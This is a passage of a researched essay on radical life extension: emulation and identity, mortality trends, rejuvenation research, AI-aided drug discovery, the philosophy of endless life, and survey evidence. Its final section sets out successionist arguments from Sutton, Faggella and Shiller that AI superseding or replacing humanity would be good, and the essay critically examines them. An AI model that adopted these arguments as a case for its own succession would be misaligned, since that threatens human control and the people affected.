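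Even a perfect emulation might not count as survival. Kurzweil compares a mind to a picture file, which stays the same whether it is on a floppy disk or a USB drive. Sarosiek objects that experience belongs to a living body with a point of view, and that software could reproduce a person's patterns of thought without anyone experiencing them. This objection is about whether the emulation would be conscious, and people who think consciousness depends only on how information is organised will reject it.

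Even if the emulation is conscious, it may not be the same person as the original. If the scan leaves the original unharmed, two people remember the same childhood, and the one in the biological body will still die. To that person, the copy looks more like a twin than a way to survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a future person with one's memories and character preserves what matters in survival, even without being the same person. The philosopher David Chalmers considers it safer to replace a brain bit by bit, so that a copy and an original never exist side by side. Kurzweil's merger with machines would be gradual in this way. No experiment could settle whether an emulation is the original person, because it would claim to be the original either way.

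### What death rates show

The best evidence about human lifespan comes from death records, and it is discouraging. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Nature Aging, October 2024), the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues analysed deaths between 1990 and 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest life expectancy, including Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. They defined "radical life extension" as a rise in life expectancy of 0.3 years per calendar year, far less than what Kurzweil or de Grey has in mind.

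*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity site Lifespan.io, summarises results showing that even this modest pace has ended, with gains slowing markedly since 1990. At current death rates, about 5.1% of newborn girls and 1.8% of newborn boys in these populations would live to 100. Even in Hong Kong, which did best, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys would. Further gains are also getting harder. To raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, doctors would have to cut deaths from all causes by about 20%.

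According to the same study, a life expectancy of 110 would require the complete cure or elimination of most of today's major causes of death. Curing disease after disease, as Hassabis hopes to do, would be a huge achievement, but it would add decades at most unless ageing itself were also treated.

Researchers who want to treat ageing accepted the paper's data but disputed its title. De Grey told Lifespan.io that the paper gives solid evidence that lifespans will not rise by more than another decade without breakthroughs against ageing, but no reason to think such breakthroughs implausible. The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150. He says the study changes nothing, because both men always agreed that the bet depended on a breakthrough. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*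 (2024) makes a similar case but concedes that no treatment aimed at ageing itself is yet in wide use.

These critics are right about the logic. Death records reflect the medicine people had, and Olshansky and colleagues themselves say that their limits are not "brick walls". But the critics ask readers to believe in a new kind of medicine based on laboratory work, without support from the historical trend.

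Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, followed people born in the same year to test whether the slowdown is a temporary effect of looking at particular years. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive year of birth between 1900 and 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Using six forecasting methods on data from 23 rich countries, the researchers instead predict gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year between 1939 and 2000, with no group living to 100 on average.

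Forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic before, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some methods underestimated the gains, but not by enough to explain the predicted slowdown. More than half of the slowdown in Switzerland, their main example, comes from smaller improvements in survival before the age of five. Deaths at that age are now so rare that preventing the rest would add little to average lifespan.

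*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for hope. It compared 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. Average gains fell by about half, to 55 days a year for men and 35 for women in the final year, but the regions with the highest life expectancy kept improving steadily. In the 2010s the record for men rose by 96 days a year, so the longest-lived Europeans have not yet hit a ceiling. Still, that is about a quarter of escape velocity, and because it measures life expectancy at birth, some of the gain comes from people who would otherwise have died young.

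Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes Amodei's argument that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so doubling again to 150 would be "on trend". But much of that rise came from preventing child deaths. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) reports that average life expectancy has risen since 1990 while maximum lifespan has not changed. At the average European pace of the 2010s, a century of progress would add about 18 years for men and 11 for women, far short of the 75 needed to reach 150.

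If AI compressed that century into ten years, however, the gains would be between 1.1 and 1.8 years per year, which would exceed escape velocity for as long as that pace lasted. Amodei's claim about speed could therefore matter a great deal even if his trend is wrong. But for people to live for centuries, the acceleration would have to continue well beyond the decade he describes.

### Rejuvenation in the laboratory

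Scientists have extended the lives of mice many times. Calorie restriction extends lifespan in most species researchers have tried, and several drugs work even when treatment starts late. *Rapamycin fed late in life extends lifespan in genetically heterogeneous mice* (Harrison, Strong et al., 2009) tested rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, on mice from the age of 600 days. The age by which 90% of the animals had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. *Inhibition of IL-11 signalling extends mammalian healthspan and lifespan* (Widjaja, Lim et al., 2024) reports that blocking a protein that promotes inflammation, starting at 75 weeks, raised the median lifespan of mice by about 25% in females and 22.5% in males.

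Partial reprogramming is a more ambitious approach that uses four genes, known as the Yamanaka factors, which can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Biologists try to switch them on briefly, so that an old cell recovers some youthful features but remains a skin cell or a nerve cell. Too much reprogramming can cause tumours. *Reprogramming to recover youthful epigenetic information and restore vision* (Lu et al., 2020) reports that three of the four genes improved the eyesight of old mice and of mice with glaucoma-like damage.

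Macip and colleagues (2024) gave the same three genes to very old mice, aged 124 weeks, and reported that their median remaining lifespan was 109% longer than that of untreated mice, at about 18.5 weeks compared with about 9. Measured from birth, however, the treated mice lived only around 7% longer.

De Grey set a tougher standard in 2004. He wanted to triple the remaining lifespan of ordinary mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal life, which would make their whole lives about 67% longer. He thought this was very likely within ten years with funding of perhaps $100 million a year. Nobody achieved it in that time, although he never had that much funding. None of the mouse results described here reaches half of his target.

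Mice may also be a poor guide to people. De Grey himself argues that the response to scarce food adds about the same absolute amount of life in long-lived species as in short-lived ones, which for mice is a matter of months. If he is right, a drug that imitates calorie restriction and extends the lives of mice by 20% would add months to a human life rather than 16 years.

### Trials in people and drugs designed with AI

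No trial has shown that a treatment aimed at ageing makes people live longer. Trials so far have been small, short or aimed at a single disease. In the PEARL trial (published in 2025), 114 people completed 48 weeks on low doses of rapamycin or a placebo. The drug did not significantly reduce fat around the organs, the main outcome, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. In 2020 a drug intended to clear worn-out "senescent" cells from arthritic knees did no better than a placebo among 183 patients.

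Partial reprogramming has only just reached human trials. In January 2026 the American company Life Biosciences announced that regulators had cleared a first study of its gene therapy for glaucoma and another disease of the optic nerve. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and fairly isolated, and doctors can measure sight directly. But even complete success would show only that the method can repair one tissue. The claim that it could rejuvenate the heart, brain and blood vessels together would still be an extrapolation from mice.

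AI has contributed more to finding drugs than to testing them. The clearest clinical result so far is for rentosertib, which treats a deadly scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported in Nature Medicine that 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than before, and those on the placebo about 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so the benefit needs confirmation.

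Hassabis's own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is at an earlier stage. It builds on AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Hassabis believes that moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computers could make it 1,000 times more efficient. In February 2026, Lichtenberg reported that the company's cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing, with human trials hoped for by the end of the year.

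### What more intelligence could speed up

Amodei accepts that progress in biology is limited by more than a lack of intelligence. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from a cleverer scientist. He says AI is limited by the slowness of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of living things and the rules that protect people.

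He is most optimistic about new tools. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or a better microscope, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, because a small number of people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck, and because many could have been made earlier. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial DNA behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see its use. These examples are good evidence that cleverer researchers could have made some discoveries sooner, but weaker evidence about how many such discoveries remain, since most of the clever ideas that failed have been forgotten.

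McCarty, a biology writer, thinks Amodei pays too little attention to laboratory work. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day, Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, and ageing takes a lifetime. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, hundreds of genes have unknown functions. One team spent six months tracing a failed experiment to a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. A more intelligent system might have suspected the gasket sooner, but only if someone had given it a way to detect the problem.

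Better tools would shorten some delays, and McCarty suggests several, including cheaper DNA and bacteria that divide twice as fast as *E. coli*. AI could help invent more. Amodei likewise expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many obstacles over time, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

Human trials are harder to shorten. Suppose 10,000 people aged about 70 join a trial. Half take a new drug, and 2% of the untreated half die each year. If the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth, the trial needs about 630 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which would take roughly three and a half years. If the drug immediately halved the death rate, about 65 deaths would be enough, and these could occur within six months. A trial might therefore confirm quickly that a very powerful drug works, but even a ten-year trial could not show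 that a treatment keeps people healthy for 300 years.

Researchers could save more time with a biomarker, a measurement in blood or tissue that reliably predicts how long someone will live. Several "ageing clocks" estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA. To trust one, doctors need evidence that people live longer when a drug lowers their estimated age, and getting that evidence takes the long trials the clock is supposed to replace. AI might build a better clock, but that clock would still need data from such trials.

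### Becker's case against Kurzweil's trend lines

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology improves exponentially because each tool helps people build the next. His best-known evidence is a chart of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, which arrive at ever shorter intervals.

Becker argues that the chart reflects how people remember history. Recent events seem numerous and important, while few events from the distant past are remembered, so almost any list of milestones will appear to speed up towards the present. Kurzweil's biological milestones mostly lead to human beings, as if they were the goal of evolution, and his technological ones omit gunpowder, Newton's physics and the germ theory of disease. Kurzweil replies that he found the same pattern in lists from fifteen other sources. That answers the charge that he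 picked the events to suit himself, but fifteen lists by modern authors could all share the same bias.

Becker also argues that exponential growth always ends. The top speed of human travel rose from that of a horse to nearly 40,000 kilometres an hour in 1969, when Apollo 10 returned from the Moon, and nobody had gone faster by the time Becker wrote. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new one to take over whenever an old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Becker answers that nothing guarantees a successor will arrive on time. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon chips about now, but they have not done so.

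Keeping up the pace also takes more and more work. Becker cites economists who found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This weakens the idea that progress accelerates by itself. It weakens Amodei's forecast less, because if AI can supply millions of new researchers, progress could speed up even while each discovery takes more effort. Becker doubts that such AI is near, and quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another slump in AI research might be coming, though none has come so far.

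Becker has a stronger case against the robots that Kurzweil expects in the bloodstream. The idea comes from Eric Drexler's proposal for molecular machines that would build things atom by atom. In a published debate in 2003, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as an engineer would like. Kurzweil thinks Drexler won, and accuses Smalley of arguing that whatever does not exist today is impossible. But Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for building molecular machines, told Becker that scaling down gears and levers "makes no sense", because matter behaves so differently at that size. He still expected doctors to use molecular machines eventually, much as they now use artificial hips and heart valves.

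## Whether an endless life would be worth living

If medicine one day stopped people ageing, whether they should welcome it would depend on what the extra years were like. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would eventually become unbearable. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a physician at a sixteenth-century court, tests an elixir of life on her. In Williams's telling, she is 342 and has been 42 for three centuries. Nothing gives her joy any more, so she refuses another dose and dies.

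Williams did not think Makropulos was unusual. He explained her boredom by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Categorical desires give people a reason to stay alive, as when someone wants to finish a novel or see their children grow up. Conditional desires matter only to someone who is going to be alive anyway. For example, a person who wants to die may still want painkillers in the meantime.

*The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) presents Bernard Williams's argument as a dilemma. If Elina Makropulos keeps the character she had at 42, only certain kinds of things can matter to her, and given enough time she will either have done them all or lost interest. She then has no categorical desires, the kind that give her a reason to go on living. If she develops entirely new desires, she escapes boredom but becomes so different that the woman who first drank the elixir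 had no reason to want that future.

A case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan makes the second half of the dilemma more plausible. In it, you are 20 and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A cure would give you about sixty more happy years but would change your personality. You would hate the sports you now love, lose touch with your closest friends and devote yourself to plans that now seem bizarre. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate to take the cure or refuse it.

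### Do the reasons to live run out?

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, find it implausible that everyone would run out of categorical desires, especially after only three centuries. They suspect that Williams's supporters imagine life's projects as books in a large but finite library. But people keep writing novels, and new diseases keep appearing for researchers to cure. Even a library that stopped growing would take a very long time to read. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books, and someone who read one every day for 1,000 years would finish less than 0.3% of them.

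The philosopher Shelly Kagan objects that new things can stop being interesting. After millions of great paintings, the next one may be different without offering anything fresh. Economists would call this diminishing marginal utility, because each further painting adds less value than the one before. But value can keep diminishing without reaching zero. If each book gave 1% less pleasure than the last, every book would still give some, although infinitely many books would together give only 100 times the pleasure of the first. Kagan's objection therefore also requires that the value eventually disappears or becomes too small to make up for the tedium.

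Fischer's best-known reply, which he first made in 1994, is that some pleasures are repeatable. People may want to climb Everest only once, but they go on enjoying food, music, sex and meditation if they leave enough time in between. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for 62 years. Lamont's example is poor, because thirst is a conditional desire and gives nobody a reason to stay alive. Music is a better example, since people do sometimes look forward to living because of what they will hear or see.

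Fischer admits that an eternity of good meals, concerts and monthly sex would lack most of what people value, including love and achievement. He asks only whether someone living that way would have any reason to prefer it to death, and it seems they would. This answers Williams's claim that every endless life would be unlivable, but it doesn't show that such a life would be good.

Forgetting might also protect people from boredom. As Christopher Belshaw points out, people can only be bored by their twentieth *Hamlet* if they remember the other nineteen. Roy Perrett finds the idea of an endless life of forgotten progress nauseating, even if the person living it never notices the repetition. Forgetting on this scale would make it less clear why the person at the beginning should care about the person thousands of years later.

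### Can someone change completely and still benefit?

Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a long life to a rope made of overlapping threads, none of which runs its whole length. Someone aged 30 could have a reason to care about their life at 1,000 because each set of their projects would have grown out of an earlier one. Marya Schechtman replies that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. Someone who learned that they would gradually become a political extremist would not find much comfort in the slow pace.

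David Benatar makes the more damaging objection that Williams's argument would also apply to children. A young child has almost none of the desires they will have at 40. *The (un)desirability of immortality* gives the example of one of its two authors, who wanted to play professional football as a child and would have found the prospect of becoming a philosopher alienating. He still had good reason to want to grow up. If a complete change of interests does not make adulthood worthless to a child, Williams needs to explain why it would make a fourth century of life worthless to an adult.

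### Values that depend on an ending

Samuel Scheffler agrees with Williams that people need to die, but for a different reason. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he argues that our values presuppose a life of limited length. We understand a life as a sequence of stages, each with its own achievements and difficulties. Ideas such as danger, loss and health get much of their importance from the fact that we can die. We also have to decide what matters most because we cannot do everything. Scheffler concludes that beings who never died might not value things in anything like our way, so they would not simply have more of what we value.

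Martha Nussbaum and Todd May made related points about urgency. Nussbaum wrote that people raise children and love their partners intensely partly because they know their opportunities are finite, though she later softened her opposition to immortality. May observed that an immortal could be a philosopher first and a novelist afterwards, which would remove one kind of regret but also make each choice less serious.

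Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer the worry about urgency by distinguishing medical immortality from true immortality. Medically immortal people never die of disease or ageing, but they could still die in an accident. Truly immortal people cannot die at all, which is hard to imagine outside religion. The biologist Austad calculated that a medically immortal person would live 5,775 years on average. At that constant risk, about 84% of people would survive 1,000 years, but almost nobody would survive 100,000.

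So medicine alone cannot produce the endless life that worries Scheffler, but the risk of accidents would not create much urgency. Someone with Austad's odds who put off writing a novel for ten years would have less than a 0.2% chance of dying in the meantime. Other deadlines would create more urgency, since a child is four years old for only one year, however long the parents live, and only one person can be the first to prove a theorem. Pereira and Timmerman add that people generally prefer to have good things sooner, and see no reason to think immortals would lose that preference.

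### What death takes away

In *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel argues that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things that more life would have brought them. The dead do not suffer, but someone can lose by missing out on a benefit. Nagel thinks death may be bad for this reason however long someone has lived. The fact that people typically die at about 80 does not show that 80 years are enough.

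In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel wrote that if he had to choose between dying in five minutes and living another week, he would always choose the week. He concluded that he would be glad to live forever. This follows only if every week remains worth having, which Williams denied. But Williams agreed with much of Nagel's account of death. He thought death was an evil for anyone who still had categorical desires, and that people can die too early as well as too late.

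### A thousand years with a way out

The argument changes if people can choose to die. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) describes a hypothetical elixir that cannot be reversed and rules out suicide. Makropulos was better off, because she could refuse the next dose. Anyone who receives rejuvenation treatment would probably have the same choice, since the treatment would need repeating.

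The option to stop matters most for arguments about risk. Gorman accepts that a few people with unusual psychological traits might enjoy immortality, but argues that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them, because they could find out only by living far longer than anyone does. David Beglin likewise warns that we do not know whether our commitments would remain important in an endless life.

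Pereira and Timmerman reply that choosing to remain mortal also risks missing out on infinite goodness. They think someone who maximises expected value is therefore at least permitted to choose immortality. But if one possible outcome is infinitely good and another infinitely bad, the expected value is undefined and gives no reason to prefer either choice. If the person can choose to die later, the worst outcome of a disappointing long life is a finite period of boredom, and the expected value is defined again.

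| Argument | 1,000 years, with the option to stop | An endless life with no way out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to live run out | A reason to stop later, but not to refuse the first extra century | A serious objection, if they really do run out |
| Character changes too much | Still applies, since 1,000 years allows several complete changes | Applies |
| Values need an ending | Barely applies, because life still ends and time is still scarce | Applies in full |
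| People lose their sense of urgency | Applies weakly | Applies, though some deadlines remain |
| Nobody can be sure of enjoying it | Applies weakly, because a mistake is reversible | Applies in full |
| Death deprives people of goods | Favours living on while life is good | Favours living on only if life never turns bad |

Being able to end one's life does least to answer the worry about changing character, because the later person decides whether to stop. If I become someone I would now despise, that person may be delighted with life and carry on. Benatar's point about children still makes this worry look weaker than Williams supposed. The option to die also helps only people who are free to take it and well enough to judge when they should.

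Aaron Smuts offers an argument that depends even more clearly on infinite time. He says immortals could take little pride in their achievements, because someone with forever to try would succeed at almost anything by persistence alone. Given infinite time, a monkey with a typewriter would produce Shakespeare's plays. But in a thousand years, even a machine typing a billion random characters a second would not be expected to produce a particular 30-letter sentence, so anyone who wrote a great play in that time would still need talent.

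### What people would do if machines could do everything

Very long lives may come only with very advanced technology. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world", where technology is mature, society is well governed and machines can meet every practical need. In such a world, having nothing useful to do might be a bigger problem than having so much time.

Bostrom distinguishes two types of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work better and more cheaply than people, but people still have some reason to exercise, learn a language or tidy the house. Under deep redundancy, those efforts become unnecessary too. A drug can keep people fit, a change to the brain can teach them the language, and a robot can do the housework. A machine might even be better than parents at much of what they do for their children.

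Deep redundancy would remove some of the best examples in Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's reply to Williams. They point out that new diseases will always need cures, but in a solved world nobody would need human researchers to find them. Repeatable pleasures would remain, because a machine cannot enjoy a concert for someone else.

Bostrom suggests several things that could still make life good. The simplest is pleasure, which he does not think we should dismiss. Experience could also have a rich texture, so that people took pleasure in things such as understanding or beauty instead of simply feeling content. And people could do things for their own sake, such as walking without a destination.

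None of this requires purpose in the ordinary sense of a goal that calls for effort. People can create artificial purpose by setting themselves a goal that they can reach only by their own efforts. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so sending a robot to drop it in would not help. Purpose can also come from what Bostrom calls sociocultural entanglement, where other people's wishes or a shared tradition require someone to act in person. If your friend wants you to write the speech for her wedding, a better speech by an AI does not give her what she wants.

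People disagree about whether invented goals are enough to make an endless life worth living. A doctor who saves a patient seems to have a kind of purpose that a golfer lacks, because the patient needed saving whether or not the doctor chose that goal. But it would be odd to want people to be ill so that doctors can have this purpose. Other people's wishes are a more promising source of purpose because they come from outside the person who acts on them. They may seem a weak source, though, if everyone knows that people have these wishes mainly to give each other something to do.

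Technology might also cure boredom directly. Bostrom distinguishes the feeling of boredom, which a mature civilisation could remove by altering the brain, from whether a life is interesting. Makropulos could take a pill that made singing wonderful again, but the same pill might make her just as fascinated by counting blades of grass. Anyone who thinks that would be a waste of a life believes that feeling interested isn't enough. If they are right, Williams's worry about running out of worthwhile things to do would remain even without boredom.

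### The full cup and fair innings

Some people think a life can be complete long before it becomes boring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living past that age is not much better. This view affects how long it is worth waiting for safer AI. If long lives add little, superintelligence offers less, and launching it early could deprive young people of years they would otherwise have had.

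The full cup view differs from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams discussed. The fair innings view concerns fairness between people. Someone who dies at 30 misses out on a normal share of life, so a 30-year-old may deserve priority for treatment over an 80-year-old. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years too, but the cup would still be full at 70.

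Bostrom argues that the full cup view confuses age with the things that now come with it. Many 85-year-olds are ill, in pain or lonely, and have little to look forward to, so it would not be surprising if more years like these had limited appeal. That does not show that extra years would be worth little to someone who had regained their youthful health, along with their friends. This objection does not rule out a milder view that each extra decade is worth something, but less than the one before.

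He also appeals to what very old people say about their own lives. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) interviewed 414 patients at four American medical centres for *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*. Using a method called a time trade-off, they asked patients how much of a year in their current health they would give up in return for excellent health. They found that 68.6% would give up at most one month. The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reports that 41% would give up no time at all.

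Only 31% of these patients rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, and about a fifth were in pain at least half the time. On average they considered a year in their current state equal to 9.7 months in excellent health. But 6% would have preferred two weeks or less of excellent health to a year as they were. Relatives and others who made decisions for the patients tended to underestimate how reluctant the patients were to trade time for better health. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up slightly less time than before.

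This is good evidence against a literal full cup. If time after 70 had almost no value, the patients would have lost little by trading several months for better health. But the researchers left out people in hospice care and those too ill to interview, who might have answered differently. They also asked about one year, and a person who wants another year may not want another century.

Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010), in *Trading years for perfect health*, found that older Americans in a national sample were more willing to trade time for better health. On average, respondents considered 10 years in imperfect health equal to 6.86 years in perfect health, which means giving up 31% of the time, compared with 19% in the hospital study. The samples and periods differed, so the gap may not mean that the two groups valued life differently.

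Research on whether people become less willing to trade time for better health as they age is also mixed. *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, a review, includes Dutch research in which older people gave up fewer years and another Dutch study that found no significant link with age. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick* describes a more consistent pattern, in which people who strongly value prolonging life give up fewer years. A refusal to trade may therefore reflect a general determination to stay alive as well as a judgement about how good the coming year will be.

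### Do people want much longer lives?

When surveys ask directly about much longer lives, the answers depend heavily on the wording. In *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would personally want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live decades longer, to at least 120. Thirty-eight percent said yes and 56% said no, yet 68% thought most other people would want the treatments. The median ideal lifespan was 90, about eleven years longer than American life expectancy at the time.

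Pew's question mentioned slower ageing but did not promise good health. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), a survey of 1,000 people by Yonatan Donner and colleagues, found that about four in five wanted to live to 120 or beyond if they were guaranteed lasting physical and mental health. Some of the researchers worked on extending life and had an interest in finding public support for it, but the contrast with Pew fits Bostrom's suspicion that many people who reject a longer life are rejecting a longer old age.

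Both surveys asked people to predict what they would want many decades later. A 40-year-old who turns down the chance to reach 120 is guessing how life will feel at 119. In the hospital study, the people who spoke for patients guessed how many months out of twelve the patients would insist on keeping. A fifth of them guessed at least three months too low, even though they already knew the patients.

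## AI as a successor to humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, whereas people who hope for very long lives want to be around for whatever AI makes possible. Successionism has a small but organised following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised in New York in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could just be a tool for people, and Vox quotes Faggella as replying that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

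### From mind children to a worthy successor

The best-known early statement of this view is *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and regarded them as humanity's offspring because they would inherit its culture and knowledge, though not its genes. Culture already changes much faster than DNA, and Moravec thought the machines would complete a shift from genetic to cultural inheritance that began when people started learning from one another. He thought people might join the machines, and imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation. But he also accepted that the machines might go their own way while humanity, like an ageing parent, faded out.

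Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In his view, the successors could be AIs or technologically enhanced humans.

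Sutton calls all four claims "clear and sure to happen". That is too confident, because even if each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. The claim about power is the most doubtful. The cleverest people do not run the world today, although the fate of chimpanzees suggests that a large enough gap in intelligence does matter.

Predicting that AI will succeed humanity does not show that this would be good, and Sutton gives a separate reason for thinking it would be. He argues that people will understand the minds they design and so be able to improve them, whereas animals and plants reproduce without understanding how they work. He ranks this shift from reproduction to design with the formation of stars and the beginning of life. In *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he said people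 should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him calling the result an "unalloyed good". Today's AI fits this description poorly, because developers design the training process but understand only a little of how the resulting system thinks.

Patel accepted Sutton's four claims but objected that the Nazis were human, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis merely because they were our descendants. He wanted AI to have good values, just as parents want their children to have them. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, but agreed that change should be voluntary. It is hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable, since a choice is voluntary only if people can refuse.

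Unlike Sutton, Faggella sets conditions for a worthy successor. In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes his subject as posthuman intelligences "that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". According to Kylie Robison, who reported on an earlier gathering for Wired in 2025, the successor must be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and to create new kinds of experience and value. The term comes from biology, where it means that a living thing continually makes and maintains itself.

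The writer David Shapiro, who used to share the view, says in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that Faggella speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. On Shapiro's account, Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. But most possible AIs would fail Faggella's test, and his January 2026 conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, *AI After Us*, included a discussion of successions to avoid. Someone with Faggella's standards could consistently want AI development to slow down until developers knew how to meet them.

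### Shiller's argument for replacement

The most careful case comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant quality that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and artistic insight. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, whether or not they were happy, so there is no reason to think that every intelligent being must age or be cruel. With its starting point about species made explicit, his argument runs as follows:

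1. How good a life is does not depend on the species or material of the being that lives it.
2. People will be able to create artificial minds that have much better lives than humans and need fewer resources.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, so supporting humans leaves less for those minds.
4. People have strong reason to improve the lives of future generations greatly when the cost to themselves is comparatively small, even if this changes who will exist.
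5. Once such minds are possible, it would therefore be good to let humanity die out and use its resources to support them.

Shiller calls the claim about future generations the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from the common view that it would be wrong to heat the planet for a small economic gain. The people who later suffered from the heat might owe their existence to that decision, since different policies lead different people to meet and have children. The decision would then leave no particular person worse off, so the wrong must lie in choosing a worse future over a better one. Shiller argues that if people have a reason not to make the future worse, they also have a reason to make it better. He adds that nearly every large policy has some bad distant effects, which people could never justify if good effects did not count.

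This is a good argument against ignoring benefits to future people, but it does not show that benefits count as much as harms. Someone who gives benefits less weight could accept climate policy and reject replacement. Shiller himself says only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He leaves open whether it is a duty and does not want to stop anyone having children.

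Shiller considers three objections. The first is that overcoming limits gives human life its depth. He replies that designers could give artificial minds limits too, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. Shiller thinks building new minds will be easier than repairing old bodies, and that even perfected humans would need farmland and living space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial minds could vary far more than people do, and that a "token number" of humans could remain in small communities.

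That last reply weakens his conclusion. If ten million people could stay without taking much from the successors, the argument supports a much smaller humanity but not extinction. The claim about limited resources also depends on the successors staying on Earth, which intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A civilisation that could use the rest could leave Earth to humans and lose almost nothing, which would be unacceptable only to someone who insisted on the greatest possible total without exception.

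The claim about species is harder to reject. Pain would be just as bad in silicon, and most people who oppose replacement can accept this. Their stronger objections are about whether the successors would feel anything, what they would want, and whether it is acceptable for humans to care about humanity in particular.

### Whether the successors would be conscious

If the successors had no experiences, replacing humanity would end eight billion conscious lives without creating any new ones. Bostrom has compared such a world to a Disneyland without children, because it would be full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

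Shiller argues briefly that machines could be conscious. Artificial parts are getting better at doing what neurons do. If neurons control everything people do, engineers should be able to build something that acts exactly as people act, and it would then be hard to deny that it has experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on being a living organism and that performing the right computations may not be enough. He concludes that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on the present path, but would become more plausible as AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

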